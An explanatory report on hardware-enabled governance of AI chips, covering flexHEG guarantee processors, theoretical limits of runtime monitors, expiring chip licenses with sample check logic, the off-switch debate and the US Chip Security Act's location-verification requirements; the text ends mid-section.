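# Which treaty and export-control rules AI chip governance policies would need to express

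## What on-chip rules are and how much logic a rule can need

An on-chip rule is a condition on the use of a computer chip that the chip, or a component sealed in with it, checks while it runs. The chips discussed here are AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centers. Researchers have proposed on-chip rules to enforce export controls and to help rival states hold each other to a treaty on AI. The proposed rules range from an expiry date to a limit on the computation that goes into one model, and they differ widely in what a chip would have to measure and calculate. Checking a date takes one comparison, while checking that a model lacks some dangerous ability could require a test program that nobody has written yet. A chip cannot determine by calculation where its user has a head office.

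### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers. A training run starts with random weights, feeds data through them, and adjusts them repeatedly until the model does better at some task. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The largest runs need far more arithmetic than one chip can do in any useful time, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster, where each chip does part of the work and passes on its results. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip examined alone may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, whatever the cluster as a whole is doing.

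US export controls limit the total processing performance (TPP) of chips sold to certain regions, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so an official can calculate it from a data sheet before the chip ships. Petrie and Aarne put the speed of Nvidia's H100 at about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800.

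A limit at the point of sale does not control what happens to a chip afterwards. The buyer can resell it, move it abroad or wire it to ten thousand others, and a government that cares about those later events needs some way to learn of them. This is harder between rival states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would expose the other side's military and commercial secrets, and that no third party exists whom all the major powers would trust with such access. A chip that could confirm that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, and disclose nothing else, would avoid this problem. The paper also acknowledges that the hardware may be unnecessary where states already trust each other enough to accept cruder and more intrusive checks.

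### The flexHEG design

Their proposal is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The original concept came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body that also commissioned the 2025 reports. The design combines a small auxiliary computer, called the guarantee processor, with a tamper-protected enclosure around the AI chip and its memory.

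The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It would read the data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt and sign what leaves, and block operation when a rule requires it. Petrie and Aarne favor placing it directly on the data path, an arrangement they call an interlock, because the AI chip can then remain a black box whose inner workings nobody has to trust. The enclosure protects against drills and probes. If it detected a breach, it would wipe the secret keys inside, and stricter versions would also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. New rules would arrive as software updates, which the guarantee processor would accept only if enough parties named in advance had digitally signed them.

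The secret keys let a device sign attestations, which are reports about its identity, software or state. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an attacker who extracted the secret key could forge these reports.

What a rule can refer to depends on what the guarantee processor can measure, and Petrie and Aarne list five sources besides a reliable clock:

- The AI chip's memory holds the state of the workload, including a model's weights, and would support claims about a model's structure.
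- The instructions sent to the chip show what kind of work it is doing, provided the chip really executes what it receives.
- Network traffic shows how chips are working together.
- Hardware performance counters give figures such as operations performed and memory used.
- Power consumption is a coarse signal, but one that is hard to fake without physical changes to the machine.

A design that combines several sources is harder to fool, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. But none of the sources covers anything outside the enclosure, so they can't show where an input came from or how an output is eventually used.

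FlexHEG remains a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo from August 2024, set the aim of demonstrating convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. An interim report from the same month by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mentions a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne referred to an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which covers one of the five sources. Both devices are far from a sealed device that checks a rule on a working cluster. Also in April 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) still called flexHEG "a proposed technology", and *The Open-Weight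 Paradox* (2026) described it as something an initiative proposes.

Part of the remaining work is manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older chips from frontier work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Replacing a component such as the network card would be quicker. Physical security is the weaker point. They found four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, but none has to shed the 1,200 watts of heat that a current AI chip can produce. They also judge that a state attacker could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. If the enclosure fails, every rule fails with it, from a one-line date check to the most elaborate, so changing a rule's logic cannot make up for weak physical security.

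### Verifying a claim and enforcing a rule

A guarantee processor can be put to two uses that make quite different demands. In verification, the owner of a chip proves something to another party, such as that a given model took less than a stated amount of computation. The device signs a certificate and the owner decides whether to hand it over. In enforcement, the device blocks work that would break a rule, whatever the owner wants. (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, adds a third function, monitoring, for detecting what chips are doing in the first place.)

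Verification needs less hardware than enforcement. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough, since the aim is to prevent anyone from interfering with many devices undetected. Software can already do part of the verification. Some processors have a protected mode that signs a record of which programs the machine loaded, and an auditor can check a training run against that record. But a developer can still run different software that lacks the checks, so Petrie and Aarne hold that software alone can verify but not enforce. Enforcement needs control over the chip's operation and an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets through.

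Enforcing a rule can also take more on-chip logic than verifying compliance with it. A device used for verification can sign a detailed log and leave the judgment to people. For claims too vague to automate, Petrie and colleagues describe a fallback in which an inspector studies the records in a controlled room while the owner watches. A device that enforces a rule must decide by itself, from what it has measured, whether to block a step before it happens. A rule can therefore be easy to verify but hard to enforce, and a proposal that promises both needs enough on-chip logic for enforcement.

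Enforcement still appeals to people because it works against actors whom punishment does not deter. It can also reveal less information, because a rule that nobody can break needs no reporting. But Petrie and colleagues warn that it gives whoever sets the rules extensive and easily exercised power over every chip's owner. They suggest an intermediate form, the binding commitment, in which owners voluntarily lock their chips into a ruleset for a fixed period and other parties can verify this.

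### Five classes of rule

Rules can be sorted by what a chip must do to check them. The table lists each class with a deliberately small example.

| Class | What checking it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-parameter rule | Code that never changes compares a measurement with stored numbers, keys or lists | Stop work when the clock passes a stored date |
| Bounded-memory rule | The chip also remembers past events, in an amount of memory fixed in advance | After a restricted model enters memory, allow only encrypted output until a restart clears it (one stored bit) |
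| Shared-record rule | Chips exchange authenticated records and merge them | Cap a model at 10 units of work. Three chips have each done 4, and only the merged total of 12 shows the breach |
| General-computation rule | The chip runs programs that were unknown when the checking code was written | Halt training unless the model passes a test that a regulator will publish next year |
| Outside fact | Nothing the chip can observe settles the matter | Serve only customers with headquarters in listed countries |

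A rule's class depends on how the rule is written, and the same purpose can often be written in several ways. Suppose a treaty aims to prevent models that can help design weapons. A rule that tests each model's abilities, with the test revised as the science advances, requires general computation. A cap on training compute, which assumes that weaker models are safer, requires a shared record. A rule that an inspector must sign off on any large run before the chip starts it requires a stored key. The last two rules need less logic, but each serves the treaty's purpose less fully, and computer science cannot determine whether that loss is acceptable.

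The last row differs from the others because adding logic to the chip cannot establish an outside fact. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching a computer system for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A signed credential can help. This is a statement by some authority that carries a digital signature the chip can check. The authority finds out where the customer has its headquarters, and the chip compares a signature with a stored key, which is a fixed-parameter check. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) bases its scheme on this division. A slow process outside the device settles questions of meaning, such as whether harm occurred, and issues a signed license, while a fast process on the device meters use and enforces the cap. The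 drawback is that power over the chip passes to whoever holds the signing key.

A rule's position on the scale doesn't depend on how much computing it takes. Petrie and Aarne consider having the guarantee processor repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations to check that they are genuine. Repeating the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's power, which is a lot for a small security component, yet the code for repeating a matrix multiplication can be fixed permanently. A short program that arrives next year might need hardly any power and still count as general computation, because nobody could have inspected it in advance.

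### What a watching monitor can enforce

Computer scientists worked out the limits of this sort of device long before anyone proposed it for AI chips. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that watches a program's steps one at a time and can do only one thing about them, which is to halt the program. He asked which policies such a monitor could ever enforce, and found three conditions:

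1. The policy must judge each run of the program by itself, without reference to other runs the program might have had.
2. If the policy rejects a run at some point, no later behavior can redeem it, since the monitor has no knowledge of the future.
3. If the policy rejects a run at all, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which means roughly that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Schneider described the monitors as automata, each with a set of states, a starting state, and a table giving the next state for each kind of step. When the table has no entry for the step about to occur, the monitor halts the program. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no entry for sending. The encrypted-output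 rule in the table above has the same structure.

A monitor can block actions but cannot force anyone to act. In Schneider's example of a shop that has taken payment, a monitor can bar the shop from doing anything else until it delivers, but cannot make it deliver, because the shop can cease trading. Similarly, a chip cannot compel a developer to run a safety test, but it can block further training until a test result exists. Petrie and colleagues phrase their evaluation rules this way.

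Schneider showed that a monitor cannot guarantee a response within a set number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. A rule that a chip must report to the regulator every 24 hours is therefore unenforceable if the owner can unplug the chip. The regulator may well be content with an enforceable rule that the chip must do no work if its last report is more than 24 hours old.

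Secrecy is harder to enforce. A rule that a chip's output must reveal nothing about a model's weights fails the condition that each run be judged on its own, because whether an output reveals something depends on what it would have been with different weights. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all unencrypted output. Schneider's result permits this substitution in general, because enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one it implies. However, the stricter policy also forbids some harmless uses, and the strictest possible policy would prevent the chip from running at all.

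Memory is less of an obstacle in practice than in theory. In principle, some safety properties need unlimited storage, and Schneider's example is a rule that depends on the running sum of a variable's past values. He doubted that this would matter for real policies. A count of a chip's operations is also a running sum, and it supports his view. Petrie and Aarne allot 12 bytes to the count, enough to store numbers up to about 8 × 10²⁸. An H100 at full speed would take more than a million years to reach that limit.

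All of this assumes, as Schneider spelled out, that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the monitored program cannot alter the monitor. In flexHEG, the interlock and the enclosure are intended to satisfy these two assumptions in hardware.

The kind of information a monitor keeps matters as well as the amount. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked monitors by the information they keep. Those that keep the least have a single state, so past events don't affect their decisions, while those that keep the most record the full history in order. Fong studied monitors in between, which record which events have happened but not their order. These can enforce some well-known policies, including the "Chinese Wall" rule that a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. They fail when order matters. For example, a policy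 might allow only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. After the first two steps of either sequence, the monitor holds the same record, {*a*, *b*}. It has to permit *c* to allow *abcd* and *d* to allow *badc*, so it also permits *abdc*, which the policy forbids.

Fong limited the information available to a monitor but not its computing resources, and the monitor's records can grow without limit, so his ranking does not match the division between fixed-parameter and bounded-memory rules. One of his observations still applies. If each event arrives with a number giving its place in the sequence, a monitor that cannot track order can enforce everything a full-history monitor can. On an AI chip, too, more detailed measurements can replace more complex logic, so a rule's class depends on what its inputs already contain. A designer who wants simple rules may do better to improve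 the labels on the data than the program that reads them.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitors with two other ways of enforcing a policy. One is to inspect a program before it runs and accept or reject it. This works for exactly the decidable properties, those for which some procedure always finishes with the right answer. "Finishes within 100 steps" is decidable, because an inspector can run the program for 100 steps on every possible input of that length. "Never writes to the boot sector of the disk" is undecidable, as are most questions about what an arbitrary program will do, by Rice's theorem. A monitor can easily enforce the boot-sector rule by intervening when such a write is about to happen. The other alternative is to rewrite the program before it runs, which can enforce some policies that no monitor can.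 For example, a rewriter can keep a file's existence secret by altering the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file.

Compute caps are easier to enforce by monitoring a program as it runs than by inspecting it beforehand. The same brute-force method could in principle determine in advance whether an arbitrary training program will stay below 10²⁶ operations, but it would take far more computation than the training run itself. A counter can block the next operation once the total reaches the cap, without any need to predict what the program will do. Several rules that seem to require deep analysis of a program become easy to enforce when the chip only has to react in time.

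Hamlen and colleagues also distinguished two reasons a mechanism can fail, which people often confuse. The mechanism may be unable to observe the relevant events, in which case no other mechanism limited to the same observations will succeed. Or it may have the information but lack the computational power to use it, in which case a stronger mechanism might do better. Rules that depend on outside facts fail for the first reason, and rules that require general computation may fail for the second.

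Schneider's conditions set the outer limit on what a monitor can enforce by watching a system and halting it, but they don't measure how much code the monitor needs. His automata may use any computable test to decide on a single step, so a monitor that pauses to run a lengthy evaluation of a model still formally counts as a monitor.

### Three meanings of "general computation"

The flexHEG memo of 2024 made its strongest demand about how much code a rule can need. It required that the compliance processor "should be capable of making its compliance determinations using general-purpose computation". "General-purpose computation" can mean at least three things, which differ in practice.

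The term "general-purpose" can describe a processor that can run any program, as opposed to a circuit wired for one task. Such a processor is easy to supply. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU already contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores for housekeeping and security, and modern network cards also have programmable processors. The presence of such a core reveals little about how much logic a rule needs, because the core might only ever be used to compare dates.

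Some languages for writing rules allow loops with no limit on how long they run. No general method can determine whether a given rule in such a language always finishes, let alone what it permits. A language without these loops can express less, but every rule in it finishes within a known number of steps, and software tools can analyze the rules much more fully.

It can also mean that the rules can be replaced after sale. A device with updatable code can later enforce a rule that nobody had thought of when it was sold. Dalrymple (2025) suggested in *flexHEG*, a February talk, that policies might change as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. Yet each version of the code could still be a plain list of comparisons. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between replacing the whole system and changing values in a parameter file within a set range, and propose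 that the smaller change should need fewer signatures.

The memo's stated reason for its demand is "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". That is a good argument for replaceable code, but it does not directly support unrestricted loops or running unfamiliar programs as part of a check.

The distinction matters because everyone subject to a rule has to trust the code that enforces it. A flaw could let a rival evade the treaty, and a hidden feature could let a rival spy on the chips or switch them off. A separate guarantee processor appeals to Petrie and Aarne partly because it can be small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, but this becomes harder as rules can express more. Petrie and colleagues found this problem in Dalrymple's original plan, under which the rules would permanently restrict future rules, for example by forbidding any update that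 makes chips report to an authority. The plan would need a bottom layer of software that nobody could ever correct, and a formal language for rules that is general enough to be useful but simple enough for people to reason about what counts as a backdoor. They concluded that early versions most likely could not achieve this.

Dalrymple is more hopeful about software. In his talk he cited HACMS, a US defense research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as a demonstration that mathematical proof can rid programs of exploitable bugs, and he expected AI to make such proofs much less work. If he is right, the amount of code will matter less than it does now. However, a proof shows only that a program matches its formal specification, and Schneider had already shown that the specification can be hard to write. His two-state rule against sending after reading works only if the definition of "send"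 covers every way a message might leave the machine, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Anyone who writes "training run" or "reinforcement learning" into a chip's rules must define those terms just as thoroughly, and a richer rule language brings more such terms.

The memo's demand comes with seven sample uses, but on a first reading few of them seem to need it. Encrypting a model's weights so that only particular devices can use them relies on stored keys, as does checking that a license is genuine. Measuring whether a computation is large enough to require a license may involve many chips. Limits on total FLOP and dataset size require sums over a cluster. Proving that a developer did not use certain data, model designs or training methods is harder to classify, because much depends on how precisely the parties can define them. The clearest candidate for general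 computation is the requirement to build standardized evaluations into large training runs, but even a computationally heavy test would be fixed code if the parties settled on it before the chips shipped.

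## Licenses that expire

One of the simplest rules for an AI chip is that it may run only while it holds a valid license. An authority signs a short message permitting one chip to work for a limited time, and the chip slows down or stops when the permission expires. Before signing, the authority can check facts that the chip cannot detect, such as whether an inspector found the chip where it should be. Petrie and colleagues call the message an operating license. An older name is offline licensing, because the chip needs no live connection, and its owner can request a license by email and load it by hand.

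### The check, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest version that could work. The check below follows his but adds an expiry date and a minimum firmware version. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device, and manufacturers can usually update it. Names in capitals are values the chip stores.

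```
when a license L arrives:
    reject L unless its signature matches ISSUER_KEY
    reject L unless L.device = DEVICE_ID
    reject L unless L.number > LAST_NUMBER
    reject L unless L.expiry is later than the clock
    reject L unless FIRMWARE_VERSION >= L.minimum_version
    LAST_NUMBER := L.number
    EXPIRY      := L.expiry
    ALLOWANCE   := ALLOWANCE + L.allowance

at short intervals, while the chip is on:
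    ALLOWANCE := ALLOWANCE - cycles since the last check
    if the clock is before EXPIRY and ALLOWANCE > 0:
        run normally
    otherwise:
        follow FALLBACK (slow down or stop)
```

The signature check confirms that the license comes from the authority. The device check prevents an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one license, and the license number prevents the owner from loading the same license twice.

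The version check deals with old firmware, which may contain a known flaw or lack the license check. Many chips already have rollback protection, which means they store a version number that can only rise and won't start firmware below it. A minimum version in the license gives owners another reason to update, since they can't get a valid license otherwise. It can't replace rollback protection, because firmware that an attacker already controls could skip the comparison.

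The whole check needs seven stored values. With typical sizes for each, they come to 109 bytes.

| Stored value | Bytes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISSUER_KEY | 64 | Only with a firmware update |
| DEVICE_ID | 16 | Never |
| FALLBACK | 1 | Only with a firmware update |
| FIRMWARE_VERSION | 4 | With each update, and only upward |
| LAST_NUMBER | 4 | With each license, and only upward |
| EXPIRY | 8 | With each license |
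| ALLOWANCE | 12 | Constantly, while the chip runs |

A license with an expiry date and no allowance could omit LAST_NUMBER and ALLOWANCE, because loading it again does not change the date. It is therefore a fixed-parameter rule. A metered license, which permits a limited amount of use, also requires the chip to remember which licenses it has accepted and how much of the allowance is left. Those two numbers are all that make it a bounded-memory rule.

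### Why refusing to renew works

An authority cannot shut down a particular chip by sending it a stop command if the owner is determined to keep it running, because the owner controls every cable leading to the chip and can filter out the command or disconnect the network. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that the chip may be in an unknown place and shielded from radio signals.

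A chip with an expiring license halts if it doesn't receive a renewal. An owner can't keep it running by blocking messages from the authority, because that also blocks the renewals. Petrie calls this design a deadman's switch, and Petrie and colleagues consider it the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. It also stays within Schneider's limits on monitors, since the chip only has to halt.

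Expiring licenses burden every law-abiding owner, who has to keep renewing them and whose chips eventually stop if the licensing authority breaks down. A stop command would affect only the owner it was aimed at.

### Three months or one week

Refusal also takes time to have an effect. Suppose licenses last three months and the authority decides to cut off one owner. If it renewed that owner's licenses yesterday, the chips will run for almost three more months. If the decision comes at a random time, the chips will run for about six and a half more weeks on average.

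Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days and six times as many in three months. One-week licenses would limit them to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations before they expired. If the authority wants to stop a dangerous training run that has already begun, three months is probably too long.

Shorter licenses mean more renewals. With three-month licenses, 100,000 chips need 400,000 renewals a year. With one-week licenses, they need 5.2 million, or one every six seconds. Computers can easily sign that many renewals, and the authority only has to decide on each owner, not each chip.

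Outages are a bigger problem. If every chip renews halfway through its license, a three-month license leaves more than six weeks to repair a broken connection, while a one-week license leaves three and a half days. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking any chip that has not installed a firmware update for, say, three months, and shortening or lengthening that period as circumstances require. An authority could adjust license terms in the same way, but it would have to shorten them before an emergency, because licenses already issued remain valid. A switch from three-month to one-week licenses could take three months to reach every chip.

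### Clocks and counters

To enforce a license's expiry date, a chip needs a reliable real-time clock, because an owner who could stop the clock or set it back could use the license indefinitely. The clock must either run on a battery while the chip is off or get the time from a trusted source whenever the chip starts.

A cycle counter is easier to provide. A chip's circuits advance in step with a regular electrical pulse, and each pulse is one clock cycle. Petrie chose cycles for his firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they track how long a chip spends running. A chip also probably has several internal clocks, which the firmware could compare for signs of tampering. His sample license permits 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under six days of running at two billion cycles per second.

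The counter stops when the chip does, however, so an owner can save up unused time. Suppose the authority issues each chip one license a week, good for a week of running, and the owner runs the chips only half the time. After a year the owner has 26 unused licenses for each chip, enough for six months of continuous running after the authority stops issuing them. A real-time clock prevents this because a license with a date on it expires whether or not it is used.

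To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the authority issue more licenses only after the chip attests that it has used its earlier ones. His later design uses a nonce, a random number that the chip generates for each request. The license is valid only for that number, so nobody can collect licenses in advance, and the allowance starts from zero whenever the power comes on. But an owner might still leave a chip on and idle while loading one license after another, since the allowance falls only when the chip computes. A ceiling on the allowance would prevent this, though it would require storing one more number. The authority could also limit how often it answers requests.

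Both of Petrie's designs lose the unused part of a license when the power goes off. This is a nuisance for an honest owner whose machine crashes, but saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't.

Cycles measure running time rather than work, because a chip uses them up even while it waits for data. A license could instead count arithmetic operations, which would put a crude cap on training compute. If an authority licenses 1,000 chips for 10²² operations each, their owner cannot use them to put more than 10²⁵ operations into any model. The chips don't have to exchange records, because the authority fixed the total in advance. But the limit covers all of the owner's work, including harmless work, and two owners could still pool their allowances to train one model. Capping each model separately would require the chips to track which work belongs to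 which model.

### From firmware to dedicated circuits

Petrie's 2024 design was meant to be quick to deploy. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that a firmware update could bring licensing to chips already in use within a year. He rated these hardware features as highly important:

- secure boot, which lets a chip start only firmware that the manufacturer has signed
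- rollback protection
- memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker cannot easily change, to hold the device's identity and the numbers of used licenses

Petrie gave medium importance to attestation, duplicate usage meters and protection against tampering. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. He inferred that the chip must also have some secure memory, since rollback protection depends on it.

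It is unclear how much of that memory is free. A secure way to record used licenses is to burn microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore, but Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, 100 fuses over five years would allow one license every 18 days. Such a chip would have too few fuses for weekly licenses, however simple the code. Petrie's solution is to have the chip send a new request containing random data each time it starts, so that it needs no permanent record of used licenses.

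The design offers little protection against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne describe a common one, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without defenses may then accept the false firmware.

Petrie's 2025 design addresses this by repeating the license check in thousands of small circuits on each AI chip, called security blocks. Each block would have its own random number generator, its own allowance and a permanent copy of the issuer's public key. It would perform some minor but essential task, such as routing data packets left or right, and would stop when its allowance ran out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of the H100.

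The rule in each block is simpler than the pseudocode above, because a nonce replaces both the device's identity and the license number. Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, each request specifies 50 of them at random, and a valid license must supply those 50. Someone who had seen 100 licenses would know at most half of the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge another license. If the block imposed a one-second delay per guess, that would take about a year.

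Renewing licenses frequently has drawbacks. If each chip has 1,000 blocks and each block needs two licenses a day, as Petrie assumes, 100,000 chips would need 73 billion licenses a year, or about 2,300 every second. Each round of requests would also send roughly 10 kilobytes out of the chip. Petrie concedes that this may worry operators of data centers with no outside connection, who might suspect that the requests leak information. He also notes that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work.

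Neither design appears to have reached commercial chips. Nvidia, whose H100 Petrie used as an example in 2024, said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Petrie's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building hardware-level off-switches for AI chips among his current projects.

### Several signatures, or a license for one kind of work

An authority's private key is a tempting target because a thief could use it to issue unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group. For a group of 15, the chip would store 15 public keys, which take up 960 bytes, and the number 10. It would check the signatures against the keys and reject the license if fewer than 10 matched. Whatever the group size and the number of signatures required, the check uses only fixed parameters and the code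 never changes.

The choice of *k*, the number of members who must sign a license, has large political effects, even though changing it only means changing a stored number in the same code. If 10 of 15 members must sign, a thief needs ten keys, but any six members can shut down every chip by withholding their signatures. If only 1 of 15 must sign, no member can shut down a chip that another is willing to license, but each member can exempt its friends from the rules.

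Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need a license only for certain actions, such as very large training runs, and that an authority would grant it after an audit. Checking this license is as easy as checking one for all use, but the chip first has to recognize that it is taking part in a large training run, and the pseudocode does not help with that. The chip would need a definition of training, a way to measure the run's size across many chips, and protection against owners who disguise a training run as something else. A license for all use avoids these problems because it applies whatever the chip is doing.

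Chips with secure boot already run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the license check starts with the same kind of signature check. Petrie and Aarne also mention the Intel Management Engine, a small processor inside many Intel chips that supports anti-theft functions and "capability licensing", which ties the use of a feature to a license. In both cases the manufacturer or seller controls the permission, so these examples show that the mechanism is practical but not that buyers would accept a government in that role. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, which required distinguishing mining from other work. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler to build because it doesn't require distinguishing between kinds of work.

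### The off-switch objection

If a chip stops working when its license isn't renewed, whoever issues renewals can disable it. Nvidia opposes any such arrangement. Its August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in control would create a single point of failure, help hackers, and destroy trust in American technology. The post compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

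Some of this does not apply to expiring licenses. The Clipper Chip gave the government a way to read people's messages, while a license check gives the issuer no access to the owner's data. Much of the post concerns secret controls, but a licensing scheme could be public, with a design open to inspection. A hacker also could not shut down a chip by sending it a command, because no such command exists.

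The concern about a single point of failure is harder to dismiss. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. An attacker who took the licensing service offline for longer than the licenses last would also stop the chips, at least until the service recovered.

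Trust is also a problem, especially between rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip days before the post appeared. The regulators cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia could already locate its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denies having any such control. If suspicion alone can endanger sales, an acknowledged license requirement would probably endanger them more, unless the buyer's government had a say in issuing the licenses.

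Petrie and colleagues offer two replies. One is to accept a license from any one of several governments, so that no single country can cut off another's chips. This protects owners but weakens the license as a means of control, since each government could keep its own chips running even if the others objected. Requiring a majority of signatures is a compromise, but a country in the minority could still have its chips cut off.

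The other reply is to guarantee a minimum of use through a baseline ruleset, which a chip would fall back on when its license expired. The ruleset might permit work in small clusters, or let the chip run particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. In the pseudocode, FALLBACK would point to this second set of rules, and the chip would need enough logic to check them too. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips serving finished models could operate this way permanently, with owners applying for a license only to develop new models. Losing a license would then do an owner much less harm, so owners would have less reason to fear the issuer or to obey it.

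US lawmakers have so far avoided requiring off-switches in chips. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an earlier version of the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, would have had the Commerce Department assess whether chips also needed a kill switch or a way to degrade their performance. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, provides that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording only denies that the bill mandates kill switches, though supporters have described it as a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Manufacturers would remain free to build licensed chips voluntarily, and Petrie suggested they might, because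 governments could allow them to sell such chips to customers whom export controls now exclude.

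## Limits on where a chip may run

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, has no reliable way to know where AI chips end up after export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, AI Frontiers). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. An authority could refuse to renew a smuggled chip's license only if it learned that the chip had moved.

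### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to close this gap. The original bill, as described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The version Huizenga offered in June 2026 keeps the central requirement. Commerce would have to ensure that every covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, has a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. The bill covers data-center AI chips, except those inside the United States.

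A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The definition lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- "ping-based location verification", which times signals between the chip and a trusted server
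- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

Only one of the three named options, pings, involves the chip, so Commerce could carry out the whole Act without any on-chip rule. It could also choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The Act does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, so an on-chip check would probably have to run as software or firmware on existing designs.

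If the Act became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms. If it chose to require them, it would have up to two more years to do so.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, compares the original bill, which gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement, with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allowed a year. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which would let an owner remove evidence before the inspectors arrive. The June text is also weaker than the March one, because it says only that the final rule "may include"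 a requirement to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The March text made that requirement mandatory.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's NDAA would include the Act and two other chip bills. American Compass, a conservative think tank, publicized a letter asking Congress to keep all three in the final version. Rehman expected the final version in December. Lawmakers were still weighing the Act on November 30, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

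### Measuring distance by delay

Ping-based verification relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A check has three steps:
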